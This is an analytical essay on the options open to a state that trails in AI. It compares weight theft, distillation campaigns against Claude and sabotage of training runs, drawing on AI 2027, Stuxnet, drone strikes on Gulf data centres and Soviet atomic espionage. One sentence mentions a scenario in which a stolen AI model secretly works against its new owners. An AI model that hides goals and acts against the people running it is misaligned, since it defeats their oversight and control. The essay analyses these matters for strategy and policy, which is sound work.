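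The agencies do dispute DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for the cost of training its V3 model. They call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data taken from American models. But the low price alone is weak evidence that distillation helped. The price trend that Ord cites would by itself bring the cost of matching GPT-4 down to about $5 million in two years, and V3 appeared a little less than two years after GPT-4. Distillation could still have helped, since V3 was better than the original GPT-4 and the published costs of the two models may not count the same things.

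The dates also conflict. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and its reasoning model, R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 early that year, so neither model can have contributed to the original version. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then the period they give is wrong.

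In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it had counted seven campaigns by Chinese companies since February. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that operators linked to Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the total Anthropic reported in February. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

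The methods had also become more elaborate. Companies reached Claude through intermediaries that opened thousands of accounts under invented names, and bought transcripts from resellers who had saved customers' conversations without permission. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the electronics company Xiaomi had fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information from large companies and government-linked bodies.

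Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it says it shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's data, and if so, the two accounts don't fully confirm each other. It is also unclear what counts as misuse, and Fortune (2026) placed the February complaint in a long-running debate over where standard industry practice becomes fraud.

Even if the counts are all right, they don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from American ones. At Ord's rough figure of 1,000 tokens per answer, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 150 billion tokens, or 1.5 per cent of the ten trillion that Ord assumes for training a model of GPT-4's class. The Chinese companies must still have done most of their pre-training on other data. But a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a great deal in post-training, where a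 model learns to reason and use tools, the skills that the campaigns sought. Distillation could have saved the companies months of work at that stage.

### What distillation cannot copy

Distillation needs a model that outsiders can query, so it can't reach the systems that a developer keeps for its own researchers. Even a commercial model goes on sale only after the developer has finished and tested it, and the rival then needs time to collect its answers and train on them. A state that relies on distillation can stay close behind public models, but it will always trail the ones that the leader uses for research.

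Restricting access to the strongest models seems to make some difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that only one of the distillation cases it describes involved Fable or Mythos-class models, the company's most capable. But a developer that sells a model worldwide can hardly keep every rival from learning from it, and one case may be enough. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

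The leader can also limit what a distiller gets by closing accounts or hiding the model's reasoning, and the agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the resulting data less useful. These measures don't affect someone who holds the weights.

A distilled model has several advantages over a stolen one. The state's own engineers built it for the chips they have, know how it works, and can apply what they learned to the next one. Distillation also doesn't require moving a file of several terabytes out of a guarded building, and a company can repeat it with each new release.

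As long as the leader sells models nearly as good as its best, distillation gives a lagging state much of what theft would, with less risk. Theft becomes more attractive as the leader's unreleased models pull further ahead of those it sells, as OpenBrain's do in *AI 2027*. The leader might hold back its best models to prevent distillation, but this would give rivals a stronger reason to steal the weights.

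## How much delay can sabotage buy?

The value of sabotage to a lagging state depends on how long the leader needs to get back on schedule. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the effectiveness of sabotage and the time it takes to build an AI data centre as open questions. Partial answers come from Dean's forecast, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and drone strikes on commercial data centres in March 2026.

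### What decides how long the leader is held up

Suppose a training run should last 90 days and the team saves a checkpoint every few hours. On day 60 an attack stops the computers, and engineers need three days to get them working again. They load the last checkpoint and finish about three days late. The delay from an obvious attack is therefore mostly the time spent on repairs.

A hidden fault costs more because the team keeps computing on top of it. If someone introduces a fault on day 30, the engineers notice it on day 60, and they take a week to find the cause, they have to return to a checkpoint from day 30. They lose 30 days of computing and a week of searching, or 37 days in all. As a rough formula,

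delay ≈ u + c + r

where u is the time the fault goes unnoticed, c is the time between the last good checkpoint and the start of the fault, and r is the time needed to diagnose and repair it. Saving checkpoints more often reduces c, which is usually small already, but does nothing about u. Against a hidden fault, it matters more that the team has kept its old checkpoints. If it has only recent ones, all of them may be spoiled, and it has to start the run again.

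The loss is limited even if the team discovers the fault only when the model is finished. It loses the 90 days of the run plus the time for repairs, though it could lose more if it starts again without having found the real cause. Severe faults are also easier to notice, so a saboteur can't easily keep one hidden for long. A mild fault that makes the run 5 per cent slower for 60 days delays it by only three days.

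If an attack destroys hardware, the delay depends on how quickly the owner can replace it and how much work can move elsewhere in the meantime. A leader with a second cluster of the same size can load a checkpoint there and continue within days, if it stored the checkpoint outside the damaged building. If the only other cluster has half as many chips, the last 30 days of training take about 60. The moved run also displaces whatever the second cluster was doing, such as serving customers or running other experiments.

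### Why the leader recovers

Ruining a training run does not harm the models that the leader has already finished. The leader can keep selling them and using them for research as long as one copy of their weights survives. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's speed comes largely from the models it already runs, so a successful attack on the training of Agent-3 would delay the next increase in speed but leave the company working at Agent-2's pace.

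If the attacker destroys a building, the model survives only if there is a copy somewhere else. A few terabytes are cheap to duplicate, so the leader should keep several copies, far apart, if sabotage is its only concern. But more copies in more places make theft easier, which is a reason to keep only a few in closely guarded places.

A single delay also narrows the gap only temporarily if the lagging state progresses more slowly than the leader. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent progresses at about half of OpenBrain's pace by August 2027. If an attack stopped OpenBrain completely for six weeks, DeepCent would close the gap by three weeks of OpenBrain's progress. The gap would return to its former size six weeks after OpenBrain resumed its old pace, so a state that wants to stay close would have to attack repeatedly. The leader would still reach each later milestone six weeks late, which could matter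 a great deal if the lagging state needed the time for something else, such as a treaty.

Repeated attacks are hard to sustain, because the leader's engineers learn from each one they discover what to repair and where to look next. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) reviews the work of the security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that gaining speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation usually means losing some of the other two, so most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much strategic use. Maschmeyer later added secrecy as a fourth competing demand.

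The scholar Jason Healey accepts that these difficulties are real but thinks Maschmeyer underrates how much the effects may add up when an attacker hits several systems at once and repeats the attack. Healey also suggests that past operations look feeble partly because states have not yet been "willing to play for higher stakes". That objection has some force for AI, because a government that expected its rival to gain a lasting military advantage within a year would accept risks it had previously avoided.

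### Dean's forecast of sabotage in 2027

Dean has published estimates of how much American and Chinese cyberattacks would slow the two projects in *AI 2027*. The table shows them alongside the American advantage in hacking, calculated from Dean's figures for each side's "hacking horizon". This is the length of hacking task that the side's AI completes half the time, measured by how long a top team of five people would take.

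| Date | US advantage in hacking horizon | China slows OpenBrain by | The US slows DeepCent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2.5 to 1 | 1% | 2% |
| April 2027 | 2.4 to 1 | 2% | 3% |
| August 2027 | 4 to 1 | 3% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 50 to 1 | 5% | 40% |

Dean doesn't convert these percentages into lost time. A rough conversion treats each figure as a cut in research speed and assumes that the cut changes steadily between dates. For example, OpenBrain's slowdown rises from 1 to 2 per cent between December 2026 and April 2027, an average of 1.5 per cent. Over about 122 days, that comes to 1.8 days of lost progress.

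| Period | OpenBrain's average slowdown | Days lost | DeepCent's average slowdown | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to April 2027 | 1.5% | 1.8 | 2.5% | 3.0 |
| April to August 2027 | 2.5% | 3.0 | 6.5% | 7.9 |
| August to December 2027 | 4% | 4.9 | 25% | 30.4 |
| Whole year | | about 10 | | about 41 |

On this reading, a year of Chinese sabotage sets OpenBrain back about ten days, while American sabotage sets DeepCent back about six weeks. Nearly three-quarters of DeepCent's delay comes in the last four months, when the American advantage in hacking grows from 4:1 to 50:1.

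The same figures give shorter delays if delay is measured by how much earlier each project would have reached its December speed without sabotage. Without the 40 per cent slowdown, DeepCent's multiplier would have been about 333 in December instead of 200, but it is growing so fast by then that it would have passed 200 only about 18 days earlier. For OpenBrain the difference is less than two days, so by either measure the lagging state gains very little from its attacks.

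One of Dean's examples is inconsistent with the table. Dean writes in a footnote that Chinese sabotage held OpenBrain's multiplier to 25 in August 2027 instead of 27.78, a cut of 10 per cent. The table gives a cut of 3 per cent for OpenBrain in that month, which would imply a multiplier of about 25.8 without sabotage. Dean may have taken the 10 per cent from DeepCent's row by mistake. If the footnote is right, OpenBrain's loss over the year rises from about 10 days to about 18, still much less than DeepCent's.

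Dean based the estimates partly on a poll of about ten people at an online session on AI security in January 2025. Respondents imagined a cyberwar in which China's AI could handle hacking tasks one day long. They then estimated how long the tasks American AI could handle would have to be for the United States to gain at least an extra month of lead within three months through sabotage. Their combined answer was 23.2 days, an advantage of roughly 23 to 1. Dean treats a month gained in three as a slowdown of about a third, and puts the advantage needed between 10 and 50 to 1.

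Ten people's guesses about a kind of conflict none of them has seen are weak evidence. The question was also about the leader sabotaging its rival. If the answer holds in the other direction, a lagging state would have to be more than 20 times better at hacking than the leader to gain a month in a quarter, and a state with weaker AI is unlikely to be better at all. Dean also assumes that each side's AI keeps finding and repairing weaknesses, and tentatively expects defenders to have the advantage by 2028. A lagging state that postponed its cyberattacks might then find them even less effective.

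### What Stuxnet cost Iran

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of a state secretly sabotaging another's high-priority technical project. The United States and Israel developed this malware to slow uranium enrichment at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun at high speed to separate the useful form of uranium. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed until some of them broke. According to Aanonsen, operators meanwhile saw normal readings recorded weeks earlier, and the plant's managers blamed human error.

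Most of the public evidence on Stuxnet comes from international inspectors' reports. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) worked out from these reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692, in late 2009 or early 2010. The worst damage was in one section of the plant, where Iran had disconnected 11 of 18 cascades by February 2010. Six of them were still idle in August.

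It isn't certain that Stuxnet caused even these losses. About 10 per cent of Iran's centrifuges normally failed each year, so the 1,000 that broke within a few months were slightly more than the whole plant would expect to lose in a year. PBS (2011) reported an estimate that about 2,000 had broken since the plant opened in 2007, and noted that Stuxnet was not the only possible cause. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the spike, but they couldn't rule out a batch of badly made machines.

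The six cascades that stayed idle until August held 984 centrifuges, about 11 per cent of the plant's peak number. Idling that share for six months is roughly equivalent to shutting the whole plant for three weeks. Iran's actual loss may have been smaller, since many of its installed centrifuges weren't enriching uranium anyway. The rate of production rose between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher level for months, though well below what the machines were designed to achieve. Iran also had to feed in more uranium for each kilogram it produced, a sign that the plant was working inefficiently.

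When news of Stuxnet emerged, many commentators believed that it had set the programme back badly. An assessment by Albright's research group, quoted by Iran Times in 2011, found more limited effects. Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme during 2010 and slowed the plant's expansion, partly because Iran shut down many cascades for months to limit the damage, but according to the assessment it did not "even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) reported that hundreds of new machines arrived to replace the broken ones, despite sanctions meant to stop Iran from buying nuclear equipment.

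The political scientist Jon Lindsay gave Stuxnet even less credit in 2013, writing in a line quoted by the Cato Institute that it caused at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". From 2008 to 2013 Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms.

*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) gives the most sceptical account of Stuxnet, calling the evidence for any effect "circumstantial and inconclusive". Barzashka concedes that Iran's programme might have grown faster without the attack but finds no setback in the period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. Barzashka also suggests that Iran gained on balance, because it became more careful about protecting its facilities, which made another attack harder, and could make progress quietly while other governments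 believed its programme was in trouble.

The estimates range from no measurable delay to a slower expansion over about a year, and none of these later assessments found that Iran's stock of uranium stopped growing. The attackers had spent years preparing the operation and had plenty of time to carry it out. An early version was apparently active by late 2007, more than two years before the public discovery of Stuxnet in 2010, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). This version closed valves in only six of a section's 18 cascades, which could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. The need for secrecy probably limited the damage the attackers could do in that time.

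Discovering an attack may itself delay the victim. In November 2010, Iran briefly halted all enrichment at Natanz without explaining why. Albright and colleagues couldn't tell whether the malware had caused more damage or Iran was trying to clear it from the plant. An AI company that found one hidden fault would likewise have to check for others, and might not trust its systems until it had.

Stuxnet is also discouraging for a lagging state. Lindsay argues that it showed that cyber capabilities slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones, because such attacks take so much skill and preparation. At Natanz, two technically advanced states attacked a country under sanctions. A state that trails in AI would be attacking a richer and better-equipped rival, although a country like China has far more resources for the task than most.

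But AI training may be more fragile than a centrifuge plant. When some of Iran's centrifuges broke, the others kept enriching uranium, and the uranium already in storage remained usable. In a training run, each adjustment to the weights builds on the earlier ones, so a fault introduced on day 30 can spoil the next 30 days of work. Stuxnet's small effect on Natanz's output therefore doesn't prove that a hidden fault in a training run would do as little damage.

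### How long damaged data centres stay out of service

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck data centres in the Gulf run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a nearby strike. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Their stated aim was not to slow AI research, but the strikes show how long repairs can take.

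The drones weakened buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression did further damage. AWS divides each region into separate data centres called availability zones, so that if one fails, the others can take over. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the usual backup plans failed.

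AWS became more pessimistic over time. At the end of April, after two months of disruption, it said full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data and computing resources held only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update in the coming months. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates could not be restarted. The damage in Bahrain spanned more than one zone, which was more than AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot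 Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

Many customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that itself used AWS in the region, reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were running again after moving to AWS facilities elsewhere. Its own website came back after staff restored missing data from local copies. The app of ADCB, a large bank, was still down at that point. By September, AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

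A leading AI company could likewise protect its finished models and checkpoints by keeping copies elsewhere. Moving a training run would be much harder. A website or delivery app needs a tiny fraction of a large data centre, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips close together, and few places have that many to spare. Justin Copie, whose firm is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity already is. The company would probably have to take chips away from its customers or its other research.

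How much computing a project loses when one site closes depends on that site's share of its chips. In *AI 2027*, Tianwan holds 40 per cent of China's AI compute, so a strike that closed it for six months would lose DeepCent about two and a half months' worth of computing. AWS has already had an outage longer than six months. DeepCent would lose more computing from such a strike than it loses in the whole of 2027 to the hacking that Dean forecasts, although research doesn't slow down in exact proportion to the chips lost.

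A lagging state attacking OpenBrain instead would face more widely spread data centres. Destroying a site with a tenth of OpenBrain's chips would deprive the company of about 18 days of computing over six months, still nearly twice what Chinese hackers achieve in Dean's table. To delay OpenBrain by several months, the attacker would have to hit many sites, and strategists disagree about whether it could.

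## What must a lagging state already have for each choice to pay?

A stolen model is useful only to a state that can run it, and it stays useful for longer if the state can improve it. Sabotage delays the leader, and the delay is most useful to a state that can use it to catch up. The value of both choices therefore depends on the lagging state's catch-up capacity, meaning its compute, its skilled people and their know-how. The comparison below uses round numbers to illustrate how much this capacity matters. It is not a forecast or a published result.

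### A worked comparison

Suppose the leader advances one unit a month. The lagging state advances s units a month and starts G units behind, so G is the gap in months of the leader's progress. If neither side interferes with the other, after T months the leader stands at G + T and the lagging state at sT. The gap is then

G + (1 − s)T

Now suppose that the lagging state steals the leader's best model at the start and needs d months to put it to use. By then its own work would have taken it to sd, so the stolen model, which stands at G, lifts it by G − sd. From that point it improves the stolen model at its usual speed. After T months it stands at G + s(T − d), and the gap is

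(1 − s)T + sd

Subtracting this from the gap without a theft gives

gain from theft = G − sd

The term sd is the progress the state would have made anyway while getting the copy to work. If sd is larger than G, the state's own model has already overtaken the stolen one, so the state gains nothing from the theft.

Sabotage is simpler. If it cuts the leader's speed by a fraction q for t months, the leader advances (1 − q)t in that time instead of t, while the lagging state carries on as before. So

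gain from sabotage = qt

| Case | Values | Calculation | Gap narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a state well behind | G = 6, d = 2, s = 0.5 | 6 − (0.5 × 2) | 5 months |
| Sabotage | q = 0.05, t = 10 | 0.05 × 10 | half a month |
| Theft by a state close behind | G = 1, d = 2, s = 0.5 | 1 − (0.5 × 2) | nothing |

The values are loosely based on *AI 2027* and Dean's forecast. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is using Agent-2 to speed up its research about two months after the theft, and it later progresses at about half of OpenBrain's pace. Dean expects Chinese hackers to slow OpenBrain by at most 5 per cent.

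With these numbers, a state six months behind gains ten times as much from theft as from sabotage. To gain as much from sabotage, it would have to halve the leader's speed for ten months or stop the leader's work for five. A state one month behind gains nothing from theft, so even weak sabotage is better. The two choices gain the same amount when the gap G equals sd + qt, which is 1.5 months here.

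After the theft, the gap grows again because the leader is still moving twice as fast. The first state is two months behind two months after the theft. By ten months, the gap is back to six months, compared with 11 had there been no theft.

### Fear of being behind and fear of the leader arriving

Besides the size of the gap, a state might care about when each side reaches some milestone, such as AI that can do all AI research unaided. Suppose the milestone lies 12 units ahead of the leader's present position. The table shows when each side reaches it if the state starts six months behind and moves at half the leader's speed.

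| | Leader arrives after | Lagging state arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 12 months | 36 months |
| Theft | 12 months | 26 months |
| Sabotage | 12.5 months | 36 months |

Theft brings the lagging state's arrival forward by ten months without changing the leader's date, while sabotage only delays the leader.

A government that mainly fears being behind would prefer theft, because every month it saves reduces its loss. Another government might fear the leader arriving at all, because it believes the leader could disarm or dominate other states within months of reaching the milestone. That government gains little by arriving 14 months after the leader instead of 24. Only sabotage gives it more time to negotiate a treaty or prepare its defences. The two weeks of delay that Dean expects from hackers is very little time for either, so it would need to do far more damage.

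For a close rival, sabotage could also change who arrives first. A state that is one month behind and moving as fast as the leader would catch up once sabotage had delayed the leader by a month, which a 10 per cent slowdown would do in ten months.

### Where the comparison misleads

The arithmetic holds only if both operations succeed. If the theft in the first case might fail, its average gain is five months multiplied by its chance of success. At a one-in-ten chance, that equals the gain from sabotage that is certain to work. Real sabotage isn't certain either, and a failed attempt at theft or sabotage may also harm the state that made it.

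The comparison also leaves out the main reason for theft in *AI 2027*, which is to speed up the thief's research. If the theft raised s from 0.5 to 0.6, the state would gain an extra tenth of a month for every month it used the model, or one extra month after ten. The comparison therefore undervalues theft by a state that can use the model for research.

The assumption of constant speeds is the least realistic, and dropping it favours sabotage. If the leader's research speeds up to ten times its original pace just after the theft, the stolen model is still worth the same five units. But a 5 per cent slowdown now removes ten times as much progress as before, or five units over ten months. The leader's arrival is delayed by the same amount of time, but the leader loses more progress because it would have made more each month. A state could respond by postponing its theft until there is a better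 model, as China does in *AI 2027*.

The lagging state's speed may also depend on the leader's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that today's gap in months doesn't show whether China would catch up if American companies deliberately slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic compute, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, training environments that Chinese companies have bought, and the help Chinese engineers get from American models.

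The same reasoning applies to a slowdown caused by sabotage. Suppose the lagging state advances 0.5 units a month, of which 0.2 units come from copying the leader and vary in proportion to the leader's pace. Sabotage that slows the leader by 5 per cent then slows the saboteur by 0.01 units a month. Over ten months the saboteur loses 0.1 units, which reduces its gain from 0.5 to 0.4. If all of its progress came from copying, it would lose half of the gain at a speed of 0.5 units a month, and the whole gain if it moved as fast as the leader.

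### What a state needs before stolen knowledge is useful

A state that makes no progress of its own probably also lacks the people and machines to put a stolen model to use. Its d could be very long, and the leader may have replaced the model several times by the time the copy works. The formula is therefore misleading when s is zero, because it gives theft its highest value there, with the state gaining the full G however long d is.

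In *AI 2027*, Russia steals algorithmic secrets but gets little use from them because it has no notable AI project. Its attempt to steal the weights of Agent-2 makes more sense, because a state with a modest data centre could run a finished model without having trained one.

The Soviet atomic bomb shows how much a state with its own project can gain from stolen knowledge. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) summarises the findings of the historian David Holloway, who worked in Soviet archives and interviewed many of the people involved. In September 1941 a Soviet spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, joined the American project at Los Alamos in 1944. He later told the Soviets about the implosion method, which uses conventional explosives to compress the nuclear material, and gave them a sketch of the bomb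 with its components and main dimensions.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to Holloway, the best estimates are that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb, so spying saved it roughly a year and a half to three years. Other estimates are lower. The Soviet physicist Flerov, who had worked on the bomb, said the spies saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave the same range in 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

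The people closest to the programme had reasons to favour one answer. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information explained the programme's success, and the scientists angrily published the secret record of their own work in response. The scientists accepted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said they still had many questions to solve. Decades before this dispute, an American official with no stake in it had reached much the same figure as Flerov, which gives Flerov's figure some support.

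The Soviet Union had its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. If spying saved one or two years, the Soviet Union would have needed five or six without it. Even with stolen information, Soviet engineers still had to spend those four years building reactors, producing plutonium and making the explosives. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, and prisoners did much of the manual labour.

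Holloway argues that the Soviet Union could use the secrets because its nuclear scientists were already advanced. By 1941 they had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction, and they later developed the hydrogen bomb independently. A country with weaker physicists would have got much less from the same secrets.

The case also shows that d includes more than engineering. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to make the country waste money. Stalin put serious resources behind the project only after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when he told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." Kurchatov had already been using the stolen information for years, but he couldn't tell his colleagues where it came from. He suggested promising ideas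 in seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves.

A state that stole model weights could settle some of Beria's doubts quickly by running the model and testing what it can do. It would find it harder to rule out hidden behaviour like that described by the AI Futures Project, where the stolen Agent-4 secretly works against its new owners. It might also face Kurchatov's problem. If it wanted to conceal the theft, it could let only a few engineers use the model, which would slow the research the theft was supposed to speed up.

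### Can stolen weights succeed where stolen weapon designs failed?

China's experience with stolen weapon designs suggests that copying has become much harder since the 1940s. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) conclude that a rising state no longer saves time or money by imitating the leader's technology. Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* during their naval race before the First World War. China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though it had far better access to foreign technology through trade, investment and cyber espionage.

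In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), the two explained that modern weapons are so complex that a state needs an advanced industrial base before it can copy them. Much of the knowledge involved is also tacit, meaning that skilled people have it from experience and nobody has fully written it down. Thousands of people each hold a small part, so stealing the blueprints or recruiting one key engineer isn't enough.

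Stolen designs may also be outdated, or may omit how to produce a material or fit the parts together. Very small errors can then be disastrous. Mauro Gilli's examples include slight impurities in turbine blades and tiny variations in the size of engine cooling holes. He said that China had worked on fighter aircraft engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers didn't know why.

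Political scientists often objected that a state that was determined enough would find a way to copy a rival's technology. Mauro Gilli replied that determination doesn't shorten the years of practice that some production methods require. He accepted that Imperial Germany and the early Soviet Union had copied successfully, but attributed this to the simpler technology of their time. By the 1970s, he said, the Soviet approach was no longer enough to keep up with the United States.

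Much of this argument does not apply to model weights. A thief who steals a blueprint still has to build what it describes, but a weights file is the finished product, and a digital copy has no manufacturing defects. The thief gets the result of the training engineers' tacit knowledge without having to learn it.

The thief may still have difficulty running the model. Andrea Gilli pointed out that an American component may cause unexpected problems in a Chinese aircraft because its designers made it for an American one. Developers likewise adapt a model's software to particular chips. Anthropic says that Google and Amazon are increasing production of their own chips to meet demand from American AI companies, so a stolen model might come with software for hardware that the thief doesn't have. Rewriting the software takes skilled engineers, and the time they need is part of d. But unlike a stolen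 engine design, a stolen model that is good at programming could help with this work.

The argument applies more strongly to the next model, because training one takes the kind of experience that Gilli and Gilli describe, and a weights file doesn't contain it. They also warn that such experience fades quickly without use. If a state stopped training its own models because it could steal better ones, and the leader then improved its security, the state might find that it had lost some of its ability to catch up. China isn't in that position now, because its AI companies already train models only months behind the best. Its engine makers, by contrast, were still struggling after three decades.

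Chips are much more like jet engines than weights are, because a state can steal a chip's design and still be unable to manufacture it. Anthropic notes that China began large programmes to build up its chip industry years before the United States restricted exports. China still can't produce high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) at scale, and it has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Stealing weights could therefore give China a model as good as the leader's, but not the hardware to use it as widely.

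### How far behind China is in 2026

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. In the spring of 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model up to then.

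Moonshot's Kimi K3 upset these estimates when it appeared on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website or app that users see. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute arguing that China had caught up.

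Broader assessments were less dramatic. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought its benchmark scores probably overstated its practical performance, partly because it used far more tokens than its rivals to achieve them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks. A state that wanted AI for military or intelligence work would care more about that result than about website design.

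The two sides' officials and media also describe the gap in ways that are hard to compare. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a performance gap of about 3 per cent, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). That percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, and a few points at the top of a difficult test may represent a lot of progress.

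The gap may now be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but is now aiming for the end of the year, and new American restrictions could push it into 2027. If Moonshot loses access to computing abroad, it may need 12 months or more between top models instead of six, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. These reports rely on insiders, who may want to persuade Washington that its restrictions are working or Beijing that it should offer more help.

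In the worked comparison, theft beats sabotage whenever the gap exceeds 1.5 months, so nearly all of these estimates favour theft. If China were only two weeks behind, theft would gain it nothing. The estimates compare released models, but a thief could take one the leader has not released. If the leader uses its best model internally for three months before release, the gap that matters for theft is three months larger.

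The record since 2023 suggests that s = 0.5 is too low for recent years. The gap has stayed at about seven months, which means that China has been moving roughly as fast as the United States. With s = 1, stealing a model from six months ahead gains four months instead of five, because the state gives up more of its own progress while it gets the copy working, but the gap would then stay at two months instead of growing again. Mowshowitz adds a caution about measuring the gap in months. He wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now", meaning that each month of the gap represents more progress.

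### How much compute China has

China has kept this pace with far fewer chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that gave the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent. China's share is close to the 12 per cent that *AI 2027* assumed for mid-2026. If speed depended on chips alone, s would be about 0.2, the ratio of China's compute to that of the United States. China has done much better than that, through some combination of skilled researchers, distillation and computing that its companies rent abroad.

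China's own factories seem unlikely to close the gap soon. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and thinks they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Anthropic also cites a study's estimate that America would have an advantage of about 11 to 1 if Washington tightened its controls. Anthropic is campaigning for tighter controls, but the Federal Reserve's figures also show an American lead.

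Chinese companies have eased their chip shortage by renting computing abroad, and the United States is now trying to stop them. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. Under a new American rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them.

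That limit matters much less to someone who only wants to run a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece. The 750 chips could hold about 21 copies, each able to handle many requests at once. Almost any government could run a stolen model on a small scale, but using it to automate research would take far more hardware.

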